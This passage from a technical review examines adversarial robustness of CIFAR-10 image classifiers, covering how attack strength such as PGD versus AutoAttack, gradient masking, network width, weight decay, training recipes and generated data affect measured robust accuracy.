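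A defender of the strict form could answer that the generator also adds information beyond its training data. The theorem assumes a learner with no prior knowledge of where the clouds lie, but the people who design image generators know a lot about photographs and use CIFAR-10, among other datasets, to compare designs. Some of the classifier's gain may come from that design work. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) gives some support to this. It trains a classifier on the images of Wang and colleagues and also pushes the classifier's internal representations towards those of the diffusion model that made the images. Robustness improved further, so the diffusion model evidently contains useful information that the classifier had not learned from the images.

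Either way, one can still make the weaker claim that a classifier trained with PGD needs far more distinct images than CIFAR-10 contains, even if those images add no new information about the world. Each real image may still be more useful for training than a generated one. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that generated images differ from real ones in quality and appearance, which limits their value for training.

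### Longer runs and larger networks

More data helps little without more computation. Going from 1 million to 50 million generated images improved the WRN-28-10 by only 1.2 points at 400 epochs. A run of that length uses at most 14 million generated images, leaving most of the 50 million unused. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau beyond 500,000 images to a lack of capacity, but their own results suggest a simpler explanation, that the training was too short. The same network gained another 3.6 points when it trained six times as long on 20 million images, so it could still improve.

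Capacity may matter more once the run is long enough. The WRN-28-10 gained almost nothing between 1,600 and 2,400 epochs, while the WRN-70-16 went on to reach 70.69%. The larger network led by 2.2 points with 1 million images and by 3.4 points when each network's best run is compared, though those runs differ in batch size, length and number of images.

A 2021 experiment by Gowal and colleagues suggests that network size matters most when the extra training images are poor. They treated BigGAN's images as the real data and tested networks on them. When 99% of the training images were coloured blurs and 1% came from BigGAN, a WRN-70-16 beat a ResNet-18 by 17.4 points. When all the training images came from BigGAN, the gap between large and small networks was much narrower. Better generators should therefore somewhat reduce the need for a large network.

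The argument that data is the limit began with a network that had fitted its training set but failed on new images. As Wang and colleagues added more generated images, robust accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the test set. A network that no longer fits its training images may be too small for them, so the 2017 argument about capacity applies to it again.

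## How much the measured accuracy depends on the attack

All three views rest partly on differences of one to three points. For example, making the 2017 network ten times wider added 2.1 points of robust accuracy, and TRADES and early-stopped PGD training differed by less than 2. Every attack misses some adversarial examples, and these studies used different attacks. If an attack misses more adversarial examples on large networks, or on networks trained in a particular way, those networks will look more robust than they are.

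### The 2017 network under stronger attacks

Madry and colleagues measured 50.0% robust accuracy on their wide network with seven PGD steps and 45.8% with twenty. In December 2017 they released the weights of a network they had trained for a public contest, the CIFAR-10 challenge. This network has the same architecture but is apparently a separate copy, since its accuracy under 20-step PGD is 47.04% rather than 45.8%. Later researchers attacked this copy. The first, second and fifth rows of the table come from the challenge page, and the others from Croce and Hein.

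| Attack on the challenge network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 47.04% |
| 20-step PGD, ten random restarts | 45.21% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 44.75% |
| FAB, nine target classes | 44.75% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (2018) | 44.71% |
| Auto-PGD on the score-gap loss, nine target classes | 44.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (both Auto-PGDs, FAB and Square Attack) | 44.04% |

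RobustBench also lists 44.04%, with 87.14% clean accuracy. So 20-step PGD overstated the wide network's robustness by 3 points, more than the 2.1 points gained from width. This doesn't cancel the gain, because the narrow network would presumably lose accuracy under AutoAttack too, although RobustBench doesn't list a result for it.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. They were nearly right for this network. Ten restarts of ordinary PGD made it misclassify 183 more test images than a single run did, and AutoAttack left only 117 fewer correct than the ten restarts did, though other networks lost far more.

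### Why plain PGD misses errors

A fixed step size limits PGD because large steps explore the box of allowed perturbations but overshoot nearby maxima of the loss, while small steps raise the loss reliably but stay near the starting point. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levelled off after a few iterations at almost any step size, so adding steps alone doesn't make the attack much stronger.

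Auto-PGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the box, and adds some momentum from the previous step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since.

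The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but an attack succeeds only if a wrong class becomes more probable than the correct one. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and two wrong classes 0.33 each. The loss is 1.08, but the answer is still right. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50. The loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first perturbation over the second, so it fails even though a successful perturbation exists.

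Cross-entropy can also leave PGD with no direction to follow. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the corresponding probability, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient is harmless, but computers round very small numbers to exactly zero. For example, if three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the first is correct, its probability is 0.67 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 200 pushes the probabilities of the wrong classes below $10^{-86}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The network still makes the same decision on every image, but PGD can no longer move.

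To avoid this, Croce and Hein divide the gap between scores by another gap:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. This "difference of logits ratio" is positive only when the answer is wrong. In the example it is −1/2 before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which replaces the best wrong class in the numerator with a chosen class $t$ (and adjusts the denominator), and tries all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10. An untargeted attack pursues whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, even if another would be easier to reach in the end. On the main network of Rice and colleagues, trying each target reduced accuracy from 55.72% to 53.43%. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy stopped at 57.00%.

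Replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted DLR loss lowered average measured accuracy across 43 networks by 4.4 points for the best standard PGD and 5.5 points for Auto-PGD. Switching from standard PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. Several of these networks had defences that defeat cross-entropy attacks almost completely, which inflates the average effect of changing the loss.

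FAB, the third part of AutoAttack, searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation by treating the boundary between the correct class and one target class as flat at each step. Square Attack uses no gradients, so unhelpful gradients don't affect it. It was by far the weakest of the four attacks on the 2017 network, but it is useful against unusual designs. On one network whose layers keep only their largest activations, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%.

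On ordinary PGD-trained networks, targeted Auto-PGD alone lowers measured accuracy nearly as far as the full ensemble does. The full ensemble lowered the accuracy of Rice and colleagues' network by only another 0.01 points, and that of the 2017 network by another 0.24.

### Corrections that change the ranking

Croce and Hein re-evaluated published accuracy figures and found that they were too high by different amounts, so comparisons between papers based on the original figures may not hold.

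| Network | Published | AutoAttack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 challenge network | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| Zhang and colleagues, TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | −3.35 |
| Rice and colleagues, early-stopped PGD training | 58% | 53.42% | −4.58 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 500,000 extra images | 62.5% | 59.53% | −2.97 |
| Uesato and colleagues, 200,000 extra images | 56.30% | 56.03% | −0.27 |

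(The TRADES figure is the one Croce and Hein quote as published. It is slightly below the 56.6% in the original paper.)

In the published figures, a network trained with early stopping on CIFAR-10 alone is 1.7 points more accurate under attack than the deep network that Uesato and colleagues trained with extra images. Under AutoAttack, it is 2.6 points less accurate. The published figures favoured early stopping partly because Uesato and colleagues had tested their network with a stronger attack, which targeted every wrong class. AutoAttack therefore lowered their network's measured accuracy only slightly.

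AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 out of 49 deterministic networks. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 percentage points of the published figure, which came from a PGD attack with 200 steps and 180 starting points. A careful PGD evaluation can therefore match AutoAttack, but it takes much more computation.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. The rounding problem above is one cause. A common symptom is that adversarial images made on a different network lower a network's accuracy more than images made on the network itself, even though an attacker with access to the network has more information. The 2017 network doesn't show this symptom, since PGD images from an independent copy lowered its accuracy much less than those made with its own gradients.

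Masking can arise unintentionally. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 and extra unlabelled images with MART, a form of adversarial training whose loss treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently. The model had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under a stronger suite of attacks. These were two versions of Auto-PGD, each with 100 steps and five restarts, and MultiTargeted with 200 steps and ten restarts. An accuracy of 71% would have looked like a very large advance in 2020, but more than 10 points of it were due to the weakness of the 20-step attack.

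Their second case changed only the loss that the attacker maximises during training. The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the correct class's score. It seems sensible because it directly tracks the classifier's decision, and researchers often use it for testing. The table compares it with the usual losses on a WRN-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD on margin loss | Stronger suite |
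|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, attacks on cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| PGD training, attacks on margin loss | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| TRADES, attacks on divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% |

Training on the margin loss appears to raise accuracy by 0.85 points under the weaker attack, but lowers it by 2.01 points under the suite. The network had probably learned to resist the particular attack used in training, which was very similar to the one in the weaker test.

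The table also helps show whether early stopping makes TRADES unnecessary, since all three networks were trained with early stopping. PGD training and TRADES are level under the weaker attack, much as Rice and colleagues reported, but TRADES is 1.1 points ahead under the suite. Its clean accuracy is about 2 points lower, so the two methods may still balance clean and robust accuracy differently. Pang and colleagues found about the same with matched settings.

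A weak attack can also distort the choice of checkpoint before the final test. Researchers who use early stopping choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out images under some attack, usually a short PGD. If gradient masking grows during training, this procedure favours the checkpoints whose measured accuracy is most inflated by masking.

### Whether wide networks only appear more robust

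The most worrying possibility for the capacity view is that attacks work less well on wide networks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found a case of this in small convolutional networks they trained on CIFAR-10. The widest network had 16 times as many filters and hidden units per layer as the narrowest and was 10.14 points more accurate under PGD. After they compensated for two faults in the attack, the lead fell to 0.41 points.

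One fault was the vanishing cross-entropy gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected it by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, so that the loss was no longer near zero. The other fault came from ReLU units and max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a small region. A perturbation can switch a ReLU unit on or off, or change which value is largest, and the gradient at the original image does not reflect these changes. Lee and Chandrakasan therefore kept both operations when running the network but used smooth approximations of them when computing gradients.

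The vanishing gradient was the main reason PGD exaggerated the advantage of width. In networks trained without weight decay, correcting only this problem lowered PGD accuracy by 3.79 points at width 4 and by 19.62 points at width 16. The wider network apparently produced larger gaps between its scores, which caused PGD to get stuck on more images.

This warning about attacks is sound, but it applies only weakly to PGD-trained networks. The networks behind the 10.14-point gap were trained with weight decay on clean images only. The attack also used a different threat model, limiting the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 1.0, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary training also leaves almost no robustness to compare. The width-4 network without weight decay had an accuracy of 0.03% after the vanishing gradient was corrected. When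 every network's accuracy is close to zero, the differences are too small to show whether width helps a network that has learned some robustness.

Lee and Chandrakasan tested one PGD-trained wide residual network, with 28 layers and a widening factor of 2, at the usual limit of 8/255. Their corrections lowered its accuracy from 46.89% to 45.80%. They found adversarial training among the least affected methods. A drop of 1.1 points is not negligible in a dispute about 1 to 3 points, but it could explain away the advantage of width only if it were concentrated in the wider networks.

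Pang and colleagues tested WRN-34-10 and the wider WRN-34-20 under both ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. At weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, the wider network's lead was 0.3, −0.7 and 1.0 points under PGD, and 1.2, 0.3 and 1.1 points under AutoAttack. The stronger attack increased the measured benefit of width each time. At a weight decay of 0.0002 it turned an apparent loss into a 0.3-point lead, which could easily be chance, but nothing in these results suggests that PGD overstated the benefit of width.

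### Where AutoAttack fails

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, as PGD does. The best evidence that this bound is fairly tight for ordinary adversarially trained networks is that other strong attacks hardly lower it. The attack suite of Gowal and colleagues gave 53.38% for the network of Rice and colleagues and 59.47% for that of Carmon and colleagues, both within 0.06 points of AutoAttack. Both evaluations include Auto-PGD, so they could miss the same adversarial examples. There is some reassurance in the results of MALT, an attack from 2024, which lowered the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a WRN-70-16 trained by Wang and colleagues only from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench.

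In RobustBench's April 2026 table, three additions to existing networks raise the measured accuracy under AutoAttack but lower it under the best known attack on each network.

| Addition | Original network, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
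| Neural ODE block on a WRN-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse is an operation inserted into a trained network to make its internal features sparser. The corrected figures come from Auto-PGD with a substitute for the operation's gradient, a technique Lee and Chandrakasan also used for ReLU units. A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. Evaluators caused more misclassifications in a network with this block by also using perturbations made on the original network, which suggests that the block had mostly obstructed the gradients.

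AutoAttack's fixed budget can also be too small. The network on which FAB had failed completely had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD lowered that to 7.40%.

RobustBench avoids some of these problems by generally excluding networks that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when they classify an image. Unless they come with provable guarantees, such defences often obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness. RobustBench's maintainers also invite outside evaluations with attacks adapted to a particular network, partly to keep researchers from designing defences that beat only AutoAttack.

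### Which comparisons are safe

Even with a perfect attack, a robust accuracy near 50% measured on 10,000 test images would have a sampling error of about 0.5 percentage points. Two networks tested on the same images share much of this error, so it has less effect on the difference between their accuracies.

Robust accuracy also varies between training runs. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 ten times and obtained 50.80% robust accuracy, plus or minus 0.23. If 0.23 is the standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33, and chance will rarely produce a gap above 0.7 points. With the larger spread of 0.39 found in the 2021 work on generated images, that threshold would be about 1.1 points. Clean accuracy varied by 1.20 points over the same ten runs, so a single pair of runs can't reliably show whether a method lowers clean accuracy.

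AutoAttack figures from different papers are comparable to within about a point for ordinary adversarially trained networks, provided the threat model is the same. A few entries, including TRADES, use a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is 7.9 instead of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. TRADES loses about 32 points of accuracy between no attack and its limit, or about 4 points per unit. At that rate, raising the limit to 8 would lower its accuracy by roughly 0.4 points, which is as large as the 0.34-point gap under AutoAttack between TRADES and the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. The early-stopped network is also twice as wide, so these two entries can't show which training method is better.

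PGD figures from different papers are much less reliable. The corrections in the table of published results range from 0.3 to 4.6 points, so a 4-point lead can disappear after correction even if neither network is flawed. Within one paper, using the same PGD attack usually gives a fair comparison when only the width or weight decay changes, though small gaps can still change sign, as in Pang and colleagues' width experiment. The comparison is not reliable when the training loss changes, because the loss itself can cause gradient masking.

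By these standards, the larger effects in the dispute are reliable. The worst weight decay lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points under AutoAttack, robust overfitting lowered it by 9, and generated images raised it by about 10. The 2.1-point gain from width in 2017 is less reliable because it comes from one run per width under 20-step PGD, and two copies of the wide network differed by 1.2 points under the same attack.

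## Changing size, settings and data one at a time

In 2020 Gowal and colleagues measured most of the disputed factors with one training program and one strong set of attacks. They trained more than 150 networks, usually changing one factor at a time, so their results show roughly how many points of robust accuracy each factor contributes. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), Wu, Chen and colleagues instead changed network width and the weight of the penalty on unstable predictions together. Their results help explain why widening networks helped so little in 2017.

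### One baseline, many changes

Gowal and colleagues' baseline, a WRN-28-10 with plain PGD training and early stopping, averaged 50.80% robust accuracy under their suite of attacks. They repeated most experiments with the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images of Carmon and colleagues, which gave a baseline of 58.41%. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved robust accuracy from these two baselines.

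| Change to the WRN-28-10 baseline | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of plain PGD training | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| Widening factor of 20 | +0.98 | +1.49 |
| Depth of 46 | +1.22 | +0.99 |
| Batches of 512 | +0.88 | −0.66 |
| Training attack allowed 20% larger changes | +1.01 | +0.36 |
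| 16 attack steps in training instead of 10 | +0.51 | +0.46 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | −3.31 | −0.54 |
| RandAugment (stronger image augmentation) | −3.43 | −5.93 |
| No weight decay | −5.06 | −4.83 |

The extra images themselves gained 7.61 points, more than five times the best single change in the middle column.

A gain of half a point here could easily be chance, and the size of even a full-point gain is uncertain. For each changed setting, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on held-out images, whereas the baseline is an average. The standard deviation between runs is 0.23 points, so picking the better of two adds about 0.13 points on average.

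Bad settings lowered performance far more than good ones raised it. The baseline already used a learning-rate schedule and weight decay that earlier researchers had found to work, which left little to improve. The best remaining changes to the settings helped about as much as doubling the network's width. Someone starting from worse settings would find, as Pang and colleagues did, that settings matter more than anything else about the network.

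Pang and colleagues found that lowering weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.76 points. Gowal and colleagues found that the same change reduced it by only 0.08 points, and they saw a drop like the one Pang and colleagues reported only when they removed weight decay altogether. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the teams used networks of different depth and trained for different numbers of epochs, so the effect of weight decay may depend on the other settings.

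### Extra images and the length of the run

The 7.61-point gain does not perfectly isolate the effect of the extra images, because the runs that used them also had batches of 1,024 instead of 128 and lasted 400 epochs instead of 200. (An epoch here means 50,000 images seen, from whichever source.) Neither change helped on CIFAR-10 alone, where batches of 1,024 gave 50.60% and a 400-epoch run gave 50.16%.

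Comparing runs of equal length shows how much the value of the images depends on training time.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% | 3.31 |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% | 6.57 |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% | 8.25 |

A researcher who added the extra images but trained on a short schedule would have measured less than half of their benefit. Longer training helped only up to a point with the extra images too, as 800 epochs gave only 56.98%.

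The choice of images also mattered. Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection procedure with a different classifier and got 59.12% with their own set of 500,000 images. Using only the 200,000 top-scoring images gave 57.29%, and using a million gave 58.89%. They suspect that the lower-scoring images in the largest set were less likely to show anything from the ten classes.

### Weight averaging

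Each update of stochastic gradient descent responds to a single batch, so the weights keep jumping about even when the network has stopped improving. Weight averaging keeps a second, smoother copy. After every update, the training program sets

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ are the weights in training, $\theta'$ is the running average and $\tau$ is a number just below 1. Training continues from $\theta$ as usual, and only the final test uses $\theta'$. The average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\tau)$ updates, with recent ones counting most. For $\tau = 0.999$ that is about 1,000 updates, or two and a half epochs at a batch size of 128.

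The +1.41 in the table comes from $\tau = 0.999$. The best value, $\tau = 0.9975$, gave 52.31%, a gain of 1.51 points. With $\tau = 0.95$, which averages over only about 20 updates, robust accuracy was no higher than the baseline. Averaging over too long a period can also lower robust accuracy. With the extra images and batches of 1,024, $\tau = 0.995$ was best, and $\tau = 0.999$ lowered it by 1.25 points, perhaps because the average still contained weights from an earlier, worse stage of training.

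On CIFAR-10 alone, averaging gained slightly more than TRADES, and it needs little beyond memory for a second copy of the network. It also makes early stopping easier, because the averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, while a run without averaging can pass its best point between two checks. Gowal and colleagues note that in ordinary training, averaging finds flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss, and that it approximates a vote among several networks.

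### Activation functions

An activation function is the simple non-linear operation, usually ReLU, that a network applies to its internal signals between layers. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the value itself:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At $z = 5$ this is 4.97, almost the same as ReLU, but at $z = 1$ it is 0.73 and at $z = -1$ it is −0.27. The curve has no kink at zero, so its slope changes gradually. Earlier work on ImageNet had found that smooth activation functions increase robustness when the training attack has few steps. The proposed reason was that smoother gradients help the attack find harder examples and also improve the weight updates.

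The results on CIFAR-10 only partly agree.

| Activation | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| SiLU | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| GELU | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| Softplus | 50.61% | 57.83% |
| ELU | 49.20% | 56.48% |

SiLU was best in both columns. The paper's text puts SiLU's gain without extra images at 0.8 points, but the detailed results give 0.60, which could be due to chance. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, since Softplus is a smoothed ReLU and did slightly worse than ReLU. Pang and colleagues found that Softplus helped a ResNet-18 but helped wide residual networks less, and inferred that smooth activations help more when a network has less capacity. If they are right, part of the gain from an activation function on a small network could also come from making the network larger.

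### TRADES and plain PGD training again

TRADES had 1.11 points higher robust accuracy than plain PGD training but about 2 points lower clean accuracy, so its advantage may only reflect a different balance between the two.

Plain PGD training can also shift that balance if the training attack is stronger than the test attack. Gowal and colleagues raised the limit from 8 to 9.6 in training but kept it at 8 in testing. Plain PGD training then reached 51.81% robust and 83.60% clean accuracy, which reduced TRADES's lead to 0.1 points. With the extra images, the lead shrank from 1.04 to 0.68 points. Most of the difference on CIFAR-10 alone therefore seems to come from how each method balances clean and robust accuracy.

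Changing the inner attack in TRADES to maximise cross-entropy, while keeping the usual TRADES penalty in the loss, also raised robust accuracy to 52.76% when training on CIFAR-10 alone. With the extra images, the same change lowered robust accuracy by about half a point.

### Twelve network sizes

The most useful result on the capacity question is a grid of models at four depths and three widths, all using plain PGD training. Each cell gives robust accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 alone, and then with the extra images added.

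| Depth | Widening factor 10 | Widening factor 15 | Widening factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

On average, robust accuracy rose with both width and depth, although networks of adjacent sizes were sometimes out of order, as one would expect from run-to-run variation. Doubling the width raised it by 1.31 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.78 points with the extra images, averaged over the four depths. Increasing the depth from 28 to 46 raised it by 1.21 and 0.99 points respectively, averaged over the three widths. The smallest and largest networks differ by 2.44 and 2.73 points in the same two settings, although the largest has about seven times as many parameters.

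Doubling the width quadruples the parameter count, while going from 28 to 46 layers multiplies it by only 1.75. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have almost the same number of parameters, and each takes roughly five hours to train. The deeper WRN-46-15 scored 0.96 points higher with CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points higher with extra images.

Every network in the grid is at least as large as a WRN-28-10, so the gains are from making already large networks larger. The results don't establish how a much smaller network would perform under the same recipe.

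### Adding the gains together

Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a larger network. Their result can be used to roughly divide up the total gain on CIFAR-10 alone.

| Network and recipe | Robust accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, plain PGD training | 50.80% | – |
| WRN-34-20, plain PGD training | 52.91% | +2.11 from size |
| WRN-34-20, combined recipe | 56.82% | +3.91 from the recipe |
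| WRN-70-16, combined recipe | 57.14% | +0.32 from size |

Training changes at a fixed model size account for 3.91 of the 6.34 points, and model size accounts for the other 2.43. The difference from the last size increase, from 186 to 267 million parameters, is too small to distinguish from chance.

The gain credited to the recipe also includes the effect of larger batches, which its list of ingredients omits. The combined runs used batches of 512, and the plain ones used 128. Tested one at a time on the WRN-28-10, TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU added 1.11, 1.41 and 0.60 points, or 3.12 in total. Larger batches added another 0.88, bringing the sum to 4.00, close to the observed gain of 3.91. The gains may be nearly additive, or some may overlap while others reinforce each other. The experiments don't include the intermediate combinations needed to tell which.

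Under AutoAttack, the largest network scored 57.20%, 3.46 points above the previous best result without extra images. Most of that improvement did not need the larger network, because the combined recipe beat the previous best by 3.12 points using the same architecture, a WRN-34-20.

With extra images, the gains can be separated in the opposite order, by changing the recipe first and the network size second. The combined recipe raised the WRN-28-10 by 4.35 points, from 58.41% to 62.76%, and the WRN-70-16 then reached 65.87%, another 3.11 points higher. The larger network may also have had better images. With the selection of Carmon and colleagues it reached 65.06%, so size may account for as little as 2.3 of those 3.11 points. On the house-number photographs of SVHN, the recipe raised a WRN-28-10 by even more, from 50.08% to 56.83%, and a WRN-34-20 added only 1.19 points to that.

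Extra images remained the largest single factor even after the other factors had improved. With them, the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy rose by 8.73 points, from 57.14% to 65.87%, though the two runs also differ in learning-rate schedule and in the mix of images in each batch.

### Correct answers and stable answers

The size grid used one training objective throughout. Wu and colleagues suspected that this is unfair to wide networks, because the best balance between fitting clean images and resisting attacks might depend on width. They wrote adversarial training in a form that makes the balance adjustable:

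$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \lambda\max_{\hat x_i}\big(L(\theta,\hat x_i,y_i) - L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is any permitted change to image $x_i$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, which they call robust regularisation, is how much an attack can raise that loss, and $\lambda$ is its weight. At $\lambda = 1$ the two clean losses cancel, which leaves the 2017 objective. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the clean and attacked losses count equally, as in the earlier method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Replacing the difference in loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives TRADES, where $\lambda$ is the weight called $\beta$ above.

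Weights above 1 are a problem for plain PGD training. Collecting terms gives $(1-\lambda)L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda L(\theta,\hat x,y)$, so at $\lambda = 2$ the clean loss has weight −1 and minimizing the objective favors a high loss on clean images. Wu and colleagues had to modify the loss to use such weights. TRADES doesn't have this problem because its penalty is never negative.

They also split the measurement in two. A robust example must satisfy two conditions: the network classifies the clean image correctly, and no permitted change alters the network's answer. The share of images that meet the first condition is clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues call the share that meet the second perturbation stability. (*Robustness in deep learning* uses the same term differently, for an average over clean and perturbed points. By that measure, *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) concludes that width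 helps heavily over-parameterised networks.)

A network that labels every image a frog is perfectly stable but has only 10% clean accuracy. Training starts near that extreme, and stability falls as the network learns to tell the classes apart. Wu and colleagues found that falling stability also explains most of robust overfitting.

### Whether wide networks are less stable

With TRADES at $\lambda = 6$, perturbation stability fell as width increased, from 69.33% at a widening factor of 1 to 67.25% at 10. Wu and colleagues concluded that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation, and they derived a bound, which grows with width, on how steeply a network's loss can change. But their three measures also determine how many images fall into each of four groups, and those counts suggest a milder conclusion.

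| Widening factor | Correct and stable | Correct, unstable | Wrong, stable | Wrong, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.81% | 28.45% | 21.52% | 2.22% |
| 5 | 54.45% | 29.99% | 13.82% | 1.74% |
| 10 | 54.18% | 30.72% | 13.07% | 2.03% |

The narrow network is more stable because, on more than a fifth of the images, its prediction is wrong and stays the same under attack. A standard PGD attack raises the loss on the correct label, which doesn't require changing a prediction that is already wrong. Among images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly under attack is 62.7% at a widening factor of 1, 64.5% at 5 and 63.8% at 10, so it does not decline from the narrowest network to the widest.

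The results of plain PGD training at $\lambda = 1$ support Wu and colleagues better. The corresponding shares are 62.1%, 59.3% and 58.5%, so the wider networks' correct answers were easier to overturn. This may be partly because the extra images a wide network gets right are difficult ones that lie close to its decision boundary.

### Width and weight with plain PGD training

The next table shows results from Wu and colleagues, who varied width and $\lambda$ together on 34-layer networks and trained each combination three times. Each cell gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, then clean accuracy.

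| Weight $\lambda$ | Widening factor 1 | Widening factor 5 | Widening factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 47.99% / 77.30% | 50.87% / 85.82% | 50.12% / 85.62% |
| 1.25 | 49.24% / 74.04% | 53.10% / 84.73% | 51.97% / 86.25% |
| 1.50 | 49.11% / 72.16% | 54.15% / 84.35% | 53.25% / 85.50% |
| 1.75 | 48.32% / 70.66% | 54.36% / 83.95% | 53.65% / 85.52% |
| 2.00 | 47.44% / 69.67% | 54.10% / 83.49% | 55.78% / 85.41% |

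The comparison in the first row nearly repeats the 2017 experiment. Increasing the width tenfold raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points and clean accuracy by about 8, just as Mądry and colleagues had found. A network half as wide as the larger one did at least as well, with 50.87% (middle column).

At each network's best weight, the three widths reach 49.24%, 54.36% and 55.78%, so the tenfold increase adds 6.5 points instead of 2.1. The best weight also rises with width, from 1.25 to 1.75 to 2.00.

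However, the widest network's lead under plain PGD training depends on the 55.78% figure, which is somewhat suspect. Between weights of 1.75 and 2.00, this network's robust accuracy jumps by 2.13 points, while its clean accuracy falls by 0.11 and its perturbation stability rises by only 0.04. This is possible only if the share of images that are both wrong and unstable also rises. That share works out at 4.66% in this cell and between 2.5% and 3.2% in the other nine cells for the two wider networks. With a share of 3%, the robust accuracy would be about 54.1%, slightly below the best result at half the width. The cell may contain a misprint or an unusual set of runs. It is also at the edge of the grid, so an even larger weight might have been better.

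### Width and weight with TRADES

The TRADES grid has no such irregularity. It covers the same networks and the same attack, again with three runs per combination.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Widening factor 1 | Widening factor 5 | Widening factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% / 76.26% | 54.45% / 84.44% | 54.18% / 84.90% |
| 9 | 48.01% / 73.78% | 55.34% / 82.77% | 55.29% / 84.13% |
| 12 | 47.87% / 72.29% | 55.61% / 81.59% | 55.98% / 83.59% |
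| 15 | 47.15% / 70.98% | 55.49% / 80.69% | 55.96% / 82.81% |
| 18 | 47.02% / 70.13% | 55.43% / 79.97% | 56.43% / 82.21% |
| 21 | 46.26% / 68.95% | 55.31% / 79.25% | 56.07% / 81.74% |

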